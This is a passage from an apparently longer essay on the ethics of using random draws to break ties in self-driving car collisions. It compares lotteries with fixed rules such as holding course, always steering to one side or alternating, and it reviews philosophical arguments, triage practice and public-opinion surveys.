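It is usually a matter of chance which cyclist is on the left and which is on the right. Scanlon makes a similar point against weighted lotteries, saying there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck".

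Saunders illustrates this with five people on a ship that breaks up in a storm. Four reach a lifeboat and one is left in the water, and each was equally likely to be the one left. If rescuers always save the larger group, each person had an 80% chance of survival when the ship went down. With a proportional lottery, that chance would have been 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so all five would have preferred the rule without the lottery.

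The loss arises only because the groups are unequal. If two people are equally likely to end up on either side, each has a 50% chance under either a fixed rule or a draw. The ship example therefore suggests that a draw is unnecessary in a tie, but not that it is harmful.

Saunders also describes a fisherman who always goes to sea alone, in waters where pleasure boats carry groups of four. If he and one of these boats both get into trouble, a rule that saves the larger group gives him no chance of rescue, and this is not a result of luck. Scanlon could reply that the same fisherman might be in the larger group in a fire or a hospital, so a general policy for all emergencies evens out. That reply is weaker for a rule that applies only to cars. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car usually has cyclists going the same way on its right and oncoming vehicles on its left. Software that always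 steered right in a tie would put more than an even share of the risk on someone who cycles to work every day, and they would not be compensated for it in other parts of life.

Saunders, writing about school places, concludes more generally that an artificial lottery can be better than a "natural" one if people suspect the natural one is biased. For cars, engineers could check for such bias with traffic data. If cyclists, pedestrians or the residents of certain streets are on one side more often, position is a poor substitute for a random draw.

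### Chance and responsibility

Some people see a lottery as a way of refusing to decide. Henning grants that it can relieve the burden of a hard choice, which helps a doctor who would otherwise have to choose between two patients. A car doesn't feel that burden, so any relief would go to its designers.

In *Chance as a Value for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum argues that a machine facing a moral conflict should choose at random, so that people don't mistake it for a moral agent that has judged between them. If a car steers right because its software scored one person's death at 0.30 and another's at 0.31, the victim's family may feel that a machine judged that their relative should die. If the car had chosen at random, the family would have no such judgement to resent.

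That is a reason to avoid presenting arbitrary decimals as a verdict, but it addresses only a small part of what people would hold against the manufacturer. Designers are still responsible for choosing which options enter the draw, with what odds and within what tolerance, and each of these choices affects who gets hurt. Grinbaum's argument would also support bad choices if designers applied it to every conflict. A car that chose with equal odds between hitting one person and hitting five would avoid appearing to judge, but if every collision were fatal, it would kill two more people on average than a car that always hit the one. In the three-part design, chance can serve Grinbaum's purpose only after rules and estimates of harm have excluded the worse options.

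### Drawing lots to save and drawing lots to harm

In Taurek's example, the illness kills whoever doesn't get the drug. None of the six has a right to it, so Taurek thinks the owner wrongs nobody by giving it to someone else. Taurek is much stricter about harming people. If the five attacked David and took his own drug, they would be murderers, even if they had tossed a coin first.

A pedestrian has a right not to be run over. The car kills whoever loses its lottery, and that person has grounds for complaint even if the lottery was fair. The standard arguments for lotteries in rescue cases therefore don't apply directly to driving.

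They transfer in part. When every available path endangers someone, the car will infringe somebody's right, and designers still have to decide how to spread that risk. Two people with equally strong rights are then in much the same position as two patients with equal claims. But the paths have to be alike in how they endanger people, as well as in expected harm. Suppose one cyclist is directly ahead and another is safely to the left, and each would face a 0.30 chance of death if the car went their way. An optimiser would score the two paths as tied, but anyone who objects to redirecting danger towards someone who was safe won't regard them as morally tied.

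The two cyclists in the failing-brakes example are alike in this respect, since the car would have to turn towards either of them. Designers could ensure that the options in any draw are alike in this way by including only paths that redirect the danger, or only paths that don't.

### Bodenschatz on the user against several others

Anja Bodenschatz had earlier argued alongside Uhl and Walkowitz that machines are well suited to random choice. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) considers random choice for a different conflict, between a car's user and several people outside it. The paper starts from surveys in which many people approve of cars that would sacrifice their user to save several others, but don't want to buy one. A car that chose at random between the user and the others might be a compromise, because users would keep some protection and the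 people outside would not always be sacrificed.

Bodenschatz reviews the arguments for policies of self-sacrifice, self-preservation and randomisation. In abstract thought experiments, each has at least one moral argument in its favour. Bodenschatz then asks which features of real driving strengthen or weaken the case for each policy, and turns these into a list of considerations for programming other autonomous systems.

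Suppose a car in a tunnel must either hit the wall, which will certainly kill its user, or hit five pedestrians, who will certainly die. Choosing at random with equal odds would kill three people on average. The options are not tied, because a difference of four lives is far beyond any tolerance for error. A lottery here has to be justified either as Taurek justifies tossing a coin, by denying that the numbers count, or as a compromise that makes safe cars acceptable to buyers.

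The user's unusual position strengthens the case for a compromise. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* notes that people may reasonably find a duty to sacrifice oneself excessive, even if they think a bystander should divert a trolley from five people to one. Giving users a 50% chance would respect that view without letting it decide everything. It would also be sensible policy if it persuaded enough people to switch to cars that crash less. But situations like the tunnel are so rare that the draw would hardly change the user's actual risk. It would persuade buyers mainly by making them feel safer, and a manufacturer could do that without causing two extra deaths whenever the tunnel case occurs.

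Some defenders of cars that always protect their passengers might appeal directly to Taurek, in an argument that Klampfer (2022) sets out and rejects in *Etične in politične dileme programiranja samovoznih avtomobilov za odločanje o neizogibni škodi*. Its premise is that more deaths are no worse than fewer. It is then fair to give everyone an equal chance, and so to toss a coin between one stranger and several. The conclusion is that it is morally acceptable for a car to put its passengers first.

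The conclusion doesn't follow even if Taurek is right about numbers. A coin toss would give the pedestrians a 50% chance of surviving, whereas a car that always protects its passengers gives them none. Taurek allows David to keep his own drug, which sounds closer to what a car owner wants, but David leaves the five with an illness they already had, while the car would kill five people who would have been safe if it hadn't been on the road.

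### Lotteries in medical triage

Hospitals have planned in some detail for lotteries that decide who gets life-saving treatment. New York State's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), written for an influenza pandemic, sort patients into colour-coded groups by how likely they are to survive with a ventilator. If there are too few ventilators for the highest-priority group, the guidelines call for random selection, such as a lottery. When both children and adults are eligible, hospitals may favour children before selecting at random. The University of Pittsburgh's 2020 model policy for the Covid-19 pandemic gives each patient a priority score from 1 to 8 and breaks ties by age group before using a lottery.

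Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, object to tie-breakers like age. They argue that a consideration important enough to decide who lives belongs among the main criteria, and that one less important shouldn't decide a tie either. They think a lottery should settle any ties that remain under the main criteria. By the same reasoning, a car's designers shouldn't bring back age or helmets as tie-breakers after excluding them from the estimate of harm. The law already forbids using age this way.

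Triage supports the three-part design because responsible institutions have been willing to choose between lives by lottery when medical criteria can't separate the patients. It also uses the same order, with prognosis first and the lottery last. But the analogy with driving fails at several points.

A patient who loses a lottery for a ventilator dies of a disease the hospital didn't cause, and the hospital had no ventilator to spare. A self-driving car's manufacturer, by contrast, put the danger on the road. This difference between failing to save someone and harming someone matters more than any detail of how the lottery is run.

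Ties also arise differently in hospitals and cars. A hospital that treats hundreds of patients and has only eight possible scores will have many ties, and doctors chose this coarse scale knowing that finer predictions would be unreliable. A car's designers have to create most of their ties by setting a tolerance within which options count as equal.

Doctors can also check the inputs before a triage lottery. They can examine a patient again, correct a wrong score and hold the draw in front of witnesses, and some protocols let families appeal. When a car makes a random choice, its estimates may be less than a second old, and nobody can question them until after the crash. The people in front of the car have to rely on whatever regulators checked before it left the factory.

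## Alternatives to a random draw

Instead of drawing lots, a car that ignores personal characteristics could hold its course, always swerve to the same side, or alternate between outcomes, as Paulo and colleagues point out. All of these rules are impartial, but they distribute deaths differently.

Suppose a fleet of cars meets 1,000 exact ties between hitting one person straight ahead and hitting another to the right, and whoever the car heads for has a 0.30 chance of dying. The person ahead is a pedestrian in 700 cases and a cyclist in 300, while the person to the right is a pedestrian in 200 cases and a cyclist in 800.

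| Rule | Pedestrian deaths | Cyclist deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 210 | 90 |
| Always steer right | 60 | 240 |
| Alternate | 135 | 165 |
| Random draw | 135 | 165 |

Every rule leads to 300 deaths on average. Always picking the same direction puts the risk on whoever is usually there, whereas alternating or drawing at random shares it according to how often each group is in a tie.

### Braking and holding course

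Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car facing an unavoidable collision should brake as hard as it can in a straight line, at least if no other vehicles are involved. The reason is that braking and turning use the same limited tyre grip, and a tyre that exceeds the limit starts to slide and grips less.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, is 12 m from a person ahead, and has enough grip to accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction. If it uses all its grip for braking, it hits that person at about 5.7 m/s. If it uses 4.8 m/s² to turn, it has 6.4 m/s² left for braking, because 4.8² + 6.4² = 8². It then hits someone at the same distance to the side at about 8.5 m/s, with more than twice the energy. A swerving car may also spin and take the impact on its side. Davnall cites figures that put the driver's risk of death in a 30 mph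 impact at 3% for a frontal collision and 25% for a side collision.

On this argument, braking in a straight line usually has the lowest expected harm, so an optimiser that modelled grip correctly would choose it without needing a tie-breaker. Davnall still recommends a general rule, because a car rarely has the information that would justify a swerve. It would need data on the road's grip, the height of the kerb and whether more people are standing behind those it has detected, but it can brake in its lane with little more than the lane's position.

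The rule is less reliable when other vehicles are involved. If a truck is coming straight at the car, stopping does little to reduce the force of the collision. Davnall accepts that it may be safer to mount a low kerb before braking, if there is enough distance. Braking hard for a loose tarpaulin could also cause a truck behind to hit the car.

Most of the argument from grip no longer applies if the brakes fail. Davnall considers brake failure rare, and thinks a car should require servicing long before its brakes are likely to fail. In the failing-brakes example, holding course means driving at the two pedestrians, which has an expected 0.50 deaths and isn't tied with any other option. The tied options are steering at one cyclist or the other, and neither cyclist is straight ahead. Holding course can break a tie only if one of the tied paths continues in the car's current direction, so designers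 would need a second rule for other ties.

### Always steering to one side

A rule that always chooses the same side can settle any tie between left and right. The car needs to know only the direction of each option and doesn't use a random number or a record of earlier crashes.

Over many crashes, the people on the chosen side bear all the risk from these ties. Where traffic keeps to the right, designers could spare cyclists by choosing left, but that often means turning towards oncoming traffic, where the vehicles' speeds add up.

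The rule can also fail when a manufacturer sells the same software in different countries. Steering right takes a car towards the kerb in France and towards oncoming traffic in Britain. Designers could define the side as "towards the kerb", but one-way streets and junctions would need further definitions.

### Taking turns

To alternate between left and right, the software must know which way the last tie went. If each car keeps its own record, it will rarely alternate, because most cars will never face a second tie. If they all start with left, the fleet will almost always steer left. The manufacturer could set half the cars to start with left and half with right, but assigning the starting sides at random would amount to making the random draw at the factory.

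A shared record would let the whole fleet alternate between the two sides, so ten ties would go five to each side. Ten random draws split evenly only about 25% of the time, and about 11% of the time they send at least eight cars the same way. Alternating across the fleet would require either a connection that works in an emergency or a system that gives each car its turn in advance.

This balance is between sides rather than individual people, so a cyclist on the left gains nothing if the last car hit someone on the right.

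Designers also have to decide what the car alternates between. In one dilemma that Paulo and colleagues put to participants, the car could alternate between running over a doctor and running over a homeless person. To do so, it would have to recognise which was which, and an impartial rule is supposed to ignore that information. Alternating between left and right doesn't require it.

### When other road users can react

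A fixed rule makes a car's behaviour easier to predict. This matters most when two cars meet head-on and each can steer to its own left or right. They pass safely if both steer right or both steer left, but collide if one steers left and the other right, because they end up on the same side of the road.

Suppose each car draws independently and steers right with probability p. The chance of a collision is:

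2p(1 − p)

If each car steers right with probability p, the chance of a collision is highest with an even draw, at 0.50. It falls to 0.18 when p = 0.9, and to zero when both cars always steer right. Alternating between left and right can be worse than an even draw. If the two cars take consecutive turns from a shared record, one steers left and the other right, and they collide every time.

Two automated cars could coordinate by sharing one random number, but a human driver couldn't take part. A convention, such as steering right, works for everyone who knows it. Once most drivers steer right, doing so has the lower expected harm, so the options are no longer tied and the three-part design would not use a draw. The optimiser therefore needs to account for the other driver's likely response. Otherwise it might treat the options as tied when a convention already favours one side.

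Pedestrians can also react to the car. Davnall imagines schoolchildren running into the road in front of a car. If the car swerves, they may jump back onto the pavement and into its new path. A car that brakes in a straight line is easier for them to predict, and any impact happens at a lower speed.

Saarinen (2024), in *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, found a broader wish for predictability in interviews with five people. One feared that traffic would become a "wild west" if obeying the rules didn't make people safer. Some worried that a car free to minimise harm might hit anyone, however uninvolved. Five interviews are too few to show how common these worries are, and they concern which people a car may endanger rather than how it breaks ties. A ban on driving onto an occupied pavement addresses these worries better than a rule that always picks the same side, and it applies whether or not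 the car later chooses randomly between two cyclists.

The argument from predictability is much weaker when nobody has time to react. Suppose a cyclist needs one second to notice a car and start moving out of the way. A car 12 m away travelling at 15 m/s arrives in 0.8 seconds, so knowing its rule wouldn't help. A cyclist with two seconds might escape, but could also see which way the car was turning. Knowing the rule would help only before the turn became visible, and only if the cyclist knew that the car was automated and couldn't stop.

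Drivers further back have more time to react, but a sudden swerve may still startle them into a dangerous manoeuvre. A car that always swerves right may startle them almost as much as one that chose right at random. Whether the car swerves or brakes in its lane matters more to them than whether it chose its direction at random.

### Is holding course neutral?

In the classic trolley problem, a person can do nothing and let the trolley run on. A self-driving car has no equivalent option, because its software sends steering and braking commands many times a second even when the car stays in its lane.

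A self-driving car's designers have also decided beforehand what it should do. Davnall notes that drivers in an emergency can expect some leniency because they have no time to think, whereas designers have plenty. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?*, similarly argues that a human driver's swerve is a panicked reaction, but the same move written into software "looks more like premeditated homicide". If forethought is the problem, the objection also applies to an instruction to continue towards the person ahead.

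In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard finds that differences between driverless cars and people affect how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, published on Justice Everywhere, Woollard maintains that the distinction still matters morally but needs care when applied to cars.

The best argument for holding course is that swerving would turn the danger towards someone who was safe. This argument doesn't depend on calling holding course inaction, so it applies even though the car's software is active either way. But the person ahead is in danger only because the car is driving towards them, so the argument is weaker than it would be if the danger had come from somewhere else.

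The default also predictably puts some groups at more risk than others. In the table, holding course leads to 210 pedestrian deaths, 75 more than a draw, because pedestrians are ahead of the car more often than beside it. This risk falls more on people who walk everywhere, since they cross roads much more often than people who drive everywhere. Designers may still decide that the safety of people outside the car's path justifies this, but they should defend it as a choice about who bears risk.

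### One user or a whole fleet

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf a machine makes such choices, a question Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car could act for its user, who might face a choice like this once in a lifetime, or for a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of them at once.

In Thoma's example, a car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected deaths are 0.003 for staying in lane and 0.002 for changing lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral in a single case.

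Across 100,000 independent cases like this one, staying in lane leads to about 300 deaths and changing lanes to about 200, with only a 0.7% chance that changing lanes results in more than 250. A designer who has to settle all these cases is therefore almost certain to save lives overall by choosing to change lanes, which makes caution about the single case hard to defend.

Thoma notes Diamond's problem, that expected utility theory seems to miss the fairness of a coin toss, but sets it aside. The case for a draw is still affected by whether one considers a single emergency or, like a designer, many. Someone thinking about a single emergency might easily accept an extra 0.005 expected deaths to give each of two cyclists a chance, but for a designer the same draw means an average of five extra deaths in 1,000 emergencies.

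But Thoma's argument is so strong because the outcome is nearly certain, and here it isn't. The number of deaths in 1,000 emergencies varies by far more than five through luck alone. A fleet using the draw would have about a 40% chance of fewer deaths than an identical fleet that always steered right. The five extra deaths still count against the draw, but a designer can't be confident that they would occur.

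The unfairness of always steering to the same side is also easier to see across a whole fleet. One car steering right may look like an accident, but if every car does it, people on the right bear the risk because of a policy. This is a reason to spread the risk, though alternating sides spreads it just as well as random choice. A designer who prefers random choice needs a further reason, such as avoiding the shared record that alternation requires, which would have to work in every emergency.

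Some philosophers would let each user choose the car's ethical settings. Thoma sees some merit in this where people reasonably disagree, but the head-on case is a strong argument against letting owners choose how their car breaks ties. If half of them chose left and half chose right, two cars meeting head-on would collide half the time, just as with an even draw. A common rule would make everyone safer. Thoma accepts that users' and designers' perspectives tend to agree when people need to coordinate. The case of two cyclists beside a car with failing brakes involves no coordination problem, so the argument for a common rule there has to rest on fairness or on who is accountable for the result.

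### Who answers for a random outcome

Designers decide which paths enter the draw, so someone who loses it is not simply a victim of bad luck, as someone killed by lightning is.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody can properly answer for. The usual worry is that users have no control over the software and designers can't foresee everything it will do. A random draw adds little to this problem. Designers can't predict the result in a particular crash, but they know that each of two tied options will come up half the time. These odds are easier to foresee than the behaviour of a neural network that has learned its priorities from examples.

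Lin has considered random choice since at least 2011, when an abstract published by ASU College of Law listed a random-number generator among "novel solutions" for morally difficult decisions. A draw answers part of Lin's worry about premeditation, because nobody has planned to hit the person on the right. But the designers did plan to expose one of the two to harm, and they would need to justify that under any of the four rules.

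Compensation, unlike punishment, doesn't require fault. Designers who carefully followed a lawful rule may not be at fault, but the victim's family has suffered the same loss whether the car drew lots or followed a fixed rule, and the maker or its insurer can pay in either case. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all users of self-driving cars responsible as a group, because it is partly luck which of them meets a dangerous situation. A draw adds another element of luck, which strengthens their case for sharing the cost.

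Users bear less responsibility for the car's choice. Thoma argues that holding them responsible seems unfair when the choice makes sense only from the perspective of a whole fleet. A passenger who sees the car hit a cyclist may feel responsible despite having had no control. If regulators required every car to use the same tie-breaker, they and the manufacturers should be responsible for it, but owners would take on part of that responsibility if they could select the tie-breaker in a menu.

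A fixed rule would give a victim's family a reason for what happened, which some people might prefer, but it would not be a moral reason. "The cyclist was on the right" explains the car's movement, but if the options were tied, there was no moral reason to spare the other cyclist instead. Anyone explaining the outcome honestly would have to admit this and show why the remaining options were tied.

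### Exploiting a rule or rigging a draw

Someone who knew that cars always steer right in a tie could push an obstacle in front of one to send it towards an enemy. Choosing left or right at random, with equal odds, would halve the chance of success. But the attacker would have to make the two paths almost equally dangerous, and there are much easier ways to hurt someone.

A more realistic trick is for pedestrians to step into the road, knowing that self-driving cars always brake. This could become a serious nuisance, but it exploits ordinary collision avoidance, which a car needs whatever tie-breaker it uses.

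*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) gives randomised auditing as an example of a system that is ethically defensible partly because it is random. Someone who knew which accounts an auditor would check could hide fraud in the others. The comparison supports a random draw when someone is deliberately trying to outwit the car, but most people in its path aren't.

A random draw gives manufacturers more opportunity to cheat than a fixed side does. A company could program a draw with odds of 60 to 40 against cyclists, perhaps to protect people in other cars who might sue for larger sums. The crash would not reveal this, so investigators would need the sealed random number and the log. With a fixed side, anyone could compare the car's direction in a video of the crash with the published rule.

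With alternation, an inspector can check the sequence of choices, but insiders can also predict the next one. An employee who wanted to change the next car's direction could trigger a harmless tie on a test track to use up a turn.

Under every rule, inspectors have to check that nobody altered the estimates of harm to avoid a tie. With a random draw, they also have to check the random source and the odds, so a regulator with few inspectors might reasonably choose a fixed side, even though it spreads the risk less evenly.

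## What people say they want the car to do

A regulator choosing between a random draw and a fixed rule might want to know which one the public would accept. The best-known survey about self-driving cars doesn't show this, because respondents couldn't choose a random draw.

### The Moral Machine's two options

The Moral Machine is a website where each visitor judges 13 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each dilemma has two possible outcomes, such as staying on course and killing a woman or swerving and killing a man. Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues reported the results in 2018 in *The Moral Machine experiment*. According to Paulo and colleagues, the dataset contains 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and regions. The strongest preferences were for saving people rather than pets, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather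 than the old. Visitors also tended to save women, fit people and people of high social status.

The sample was very large but not balanced. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes the respondents as mostly young and male, though the researchers argued that the sample was broadly representative because the answers tracked national differences in income and inequality.

A larger problem is that visitors had to choose who died, so those who thought the car should ignore sex had no way to say so. Suppose 90 out of 100 visitors hold that view and split their answers evenly between saving the woman and saving the man. If the other 10 choose to save the woman, the result is 55 to 45 in her favour. The result would be the same if nobody thought the car should ignore sex, and 55 visitors preferred to save women while 45 preferred to save men.

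### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, let people ask for equal treatment. Their main study had 2,352 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. About half had to choose whom the car should kill, as in the Moral Machine, and 87.7% of them saved women rather than men. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women. Even between children and elderly people, 77.3% chose equal treatment. It was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

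In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the wording favoured the third answer, equal treatment. The other two answers mentioned killing, while equal treatment sounded harmless, though one could just as accurately describe it as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had also given 843 Americans a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support was still 92.6% for ignoring sex and 84.7% for ignoring status, but only 61.1% for ignoring age. Awad and colleagues calculated that, on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main study. The wording probably explains part of the difference, but the participants also differed, since the main study included Britons and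 matched the general population more closely.

Awad and colleagues also defended the original design. Each dilemma varied at least two features, so visitors who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and choose based on another feature. If millions had done this, the results would have shown that age was unimportant. But Bigman and Gray's figures suggest that people don't answer this way. Most participants saved women when they had to choose, but almost everyone preferred equal treatment when it was available, so people can favour one group without wanting a car to act on that preference.

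After making their choices, 585,531 Moral Machine visitors set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status, even though the same visitors' earlier choices had favoured people of high status. For age, most still favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's previous answers, which may have influenced the final setting, but the pattern was similar among visitors who moved it. The two research teams largely agree that people don't want cars to weigh sex or status, but they disagree about age.

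Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara's 2021 study, which Paulo and colleagues summarise, looked at moral outrage. Participants objected strongly to cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even when they didn't favour that group. Cars that chose their victims at random caused less outrage. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people like random choice in such studies only because it is the one impartial option available. To find out whether people want random choice for its own sake, researchers have to compare it with other impartial rules.

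### Drawing lots over other people's losses

Bodenschatz and colleagues gave participants the option of a random draw, and in one experiment the choice affected real people's pay. Students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. The computer then put them into groups of four, and one member of each group chose between cancelling one other person's earnings, cancelling two people's, and having the computer pick one of these outcomes with equal odds. In a hypothetical version, participants made the same choice but everyone kept their money.

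Two online surveys in the United States described life-and-death cases. In the first, an empty self-driving car must kill either a pedestrian on one pavement or two pedestrians on the other. In the second, an algorithm can send a specialist to only one of two Covid-19 patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival if treated or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance.

| Situation | Participants | Chose the draw | Most popular other choice |
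|---|---|---|---|
| One or two people lose pay, hypothetical | 52 | 34.6% | One loses pay: 55.8% |
| One or two people lose pay, real | 50 | 46% | One loses pay: 48% |
| Car kills one or two pedestrians | 389 | 30.6% | One dies: 67.6% |
| One of two patients gets treatment | 372 | 51.1% | Treat the 59-year-old: 32.0% |

Only the triage case resembles a tie. In the others, one option clearly harms fewer people, so the three-part design would not use a draw. A large minority of respondents accepted a draw even when it increased the expected harm, so it is reasonable to expect at least as many to accept one when it does not. But respondents could not choose to hold course or always steer to one side, and some might have preferred such a rule in a tie.

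The triage case isn't an exact tie either. The younger patient would probably gain more years of life, while the older one is more likely to survive, so the case is closer to Chang's examples of options that are hard to compare. Besides lacking a clear best option, it may differ from the car case in how emotional it was for participants, who answered during a pandemic. Bodenschatz and colleagues acknowledge that stronger emotions may have made the draw more attractive.

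People may also be more likely to prefer a draw when the consequences are real, but the evidence for this is weak. Each version had only about 50 people, so a gap as large as that between 34.6% and 46% would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if real money made no difference.

A participant might choose the draw to avoid responsibility rather than because it is fair. Participants could not use it to avoid knowing whom they had harmed, because the instructions said they would learn the result. Bodenschatz and colleagues also asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three people, each of whom had made a different one of the three possible choices, giving more points for more moral behaviour. The person who used the draw received an average of 45.1 points, and the one who cancelled a single person's earnings received 43.6. These scores suggest that many people regard the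 draw as morally respectable. Some may still use it to avoid responsibility, since a person can think a draw is fair and also be relieved not to choose.

### Draw, inaction or alternation

Paulo and colleagues came closer to testing ties. In November 2023 they asked 102 people about a car with faulty brakes that had to kill either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Either choice would kill one person, so the options tied on lives saved. Participants could choose who would die or leave the decision to an impartial rule. Each participant saw all three dilemmas three times, once with inaction as the impartial rule, once with a random draw and once with alternation.

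| Answers included | Chose the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| All with inaction as the rule | 76% |
| All with a random draw as the rule | 67% |
| All with alternation as the rule | 61% |
| All about a man or a woman | 90% |
| All about a doctor or a homeless person | 74% |
| All about a child or an elderly person | 41% |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that inaction is the most attractive of the three rules, but nobody chose directly between them. Each percentage is the share of people who preferred that rule to choosing a victim by age, status or sex. Suppose 60 out of 100 people accept all three rules but like the draw best, and another 10 accept only inaction. Inaction would score 70% and the draw 60%, even though most people liked the draw best.

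The difference between inaction and the draw was statistically significant, but it amounted to 28 answers out of 306 for each rule. In a larger study, researchers could explain how each rule would distribute deaths across a fleet, then ask people to rank the rules. The explanation might change some participants' minds about inaction.

In 59% of answers, people favoured killing the elderly person to save the child, a preference that conflicts with the law in Germany and the EU. Paulo and colleagues suggest that support for ignoring age was higher in Bigman and Gray's surveys because the questions were directly about equal treatment. People may like equality in principle but find it harder to accept when they read that the car will alternate between killing children and killing elderly people.

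Wintersberger, Frison and colleagues surveyed 330 people online for *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* (2017). Slightly more respondents preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but respondents rated random choice as the most just and morally right. These answers may be consistent, because someone can think random choice is the fairest method and still want the car to save more people. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest using chance when other objective factors are equal, as the three-part design does.

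Random choice was even more popular in an Australian survey. Rafiee reports in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that it was the most common answer in five of six crash scenarios. The exception was a case where the car could severely injure a motorcyclist instead of killing someone. Several of the five were far from ties, including one where the car could hit either a cyclist or five people crossing illegally.

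Rafiee called the random option an "objective decision system" that considered all feasible and justified outcomes before choosing one. This makes the draw sound more careful than a coin toss, and people may have chosen it for the careful assessment rather than for its randomness. Rafiee also left the detailed statistics out of the paper for reasons of length, so the size of the lead is unclear.

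### Staying in lane

Björn Meder and colleagues tested whether people want the car to stay in its lane, as Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports. In their first experiment, 872 people considered a car that could brake in its lane and perhaps hit a pedestrian, or brake and swerve and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance of hitting the bystander was 50% or unknown.

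More than 85% of participants preferred staying in lane when they knew both risks, and about 70% did so when the bystander's risk was unknown. Participants still considered staying more acceptable when both risks were 50%, which is close to a tie in expected harm, but the people at risk were in different positions. Anyone who thought that a car should never drive onto an occupied pavement would have chosen to stay, whatever they thought about inaction.

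The result also does not help choose between the two cyclists in the failing-brakes example, where both tied options require the car to turn. A survey about that choice would have to compare choosing at random with always steering left or always steering right.

A second experiment, with 766 people, tested how the outcome affected their judgement. When the car stayed in its lane, people judged its behaviour similarly whether or not it hit someone. When it swerved, about 40% preferred swerving if nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did if the car hit someone. A manufacturer should probably expect a similar reaction if its car chooses at random to swerve and then hits someone, even if people had approved of the random choice beforehand.

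### Lotteries between patients

Hospital surveys can show whether people accept a lottery for urgent life-or-death decisions, though these decisions don't involve a car's default path. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe which of two patients should get the only available ventilator. Each person judged ten pairs of patients and could choose a random draw in the last five. Participants chose the draw for 20.3% of those pairs, and 61.6% of them chose it at least once.

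Participants also rated eight ways of allocating ventilators from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). Random selection came last, with an average of 2.4, and giving priority to the patients most likely to survive came first, with 5.0. But participants were told that random selection meant hospitals should ignore individual characteristics altogether, so they could reject it and still accept a lottery between patients with the same prognosis.

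The patients in each pair differed in at least one of eight characteristics, such as age, chance of survival, vaccination and whether they had children. Age and chance of survival had the largest effects on people's choices. Each had three possible values, assigned independently at random, so the patients matched on both in only about one pair in nine. Keßler and Krumpal report how often people chose the draw across all pairs, which doesn't show how often they chose it in these near-ties.

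Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker*, asked 47 participants how to choose between patients with similar chances of survival. The participants spent a day learning about triage from experts and met again a week later for a four-hour discussion. They preferred to break ties in favour of patients who had lived through fewer stages of life, and generally regarded a lottery as a last resort.

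Some objected that a lottery treated life as a game or let doctors avoid a decision. Others warmed to the idea. One participant had been "completely against it" a week earlier but now thought it might be the fairest method because everyone had the same chance. The sample was too small and unrepresentative to show how common such changes are, but the results suggest that people may answer a quick online survey differently than they would after discussion.

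Treating a lottery as a "last resort" could still mean that cars use one in every tie. The Canadian participants ranked a lottery below a criterion based on age, which the German and EU rules exclude. They were also wary of ranking patients by their value to society. Without such criteria, a hospital has few options other than a lottery, but a car could also follow a fixed rule.

There is anecdotal evidence that people can accept a lottery even after losing one. Bodenschatz and colleagues mention hospitals in Pennsylvania that allocated the Covid-19 drug remdesivir by lottery, where patients who didn't receive it still supported the system. None of the surveys about cars asked participants to imagine that they might lose the draw themselves. Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that people who are at risk may find a draw more acceptable than being sacrificed for certain, but they didn't test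 this.

### Should the majority decide?

Some researchers have proposed using survey answers to program cars directly. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes the method as representing each person's preferences as a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, and averaging the lists. A car facing a dilemma would score each option with the average weights and choose the option with the highest score.

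Averaging can turn a slight majority into a rule that always favours the same people. Suppose 52% of voters would rather spare a pedestrian, scored as +1, and 48% would rather spare a cyclist, scored as −1, with equally strong preferences. The average is 0.04 in the pedestrian's favour, so if the options were otherwise equal, the car would hit the cyclist every time. A random draw would give both the same chance, but it is used only for ties, and averaging would hardly ever produce one.

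Bigman and Gray raise a more basic objection. If the Moral Machine had asked people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the answers might have revealed racial bias, but that would be no reason to build racist cars, and most people would not want them. Nor is a majority preference for saving the young a reason to build cars that favour them, because a person's right not to be singled out for their age doesn't depend on how many people support it.

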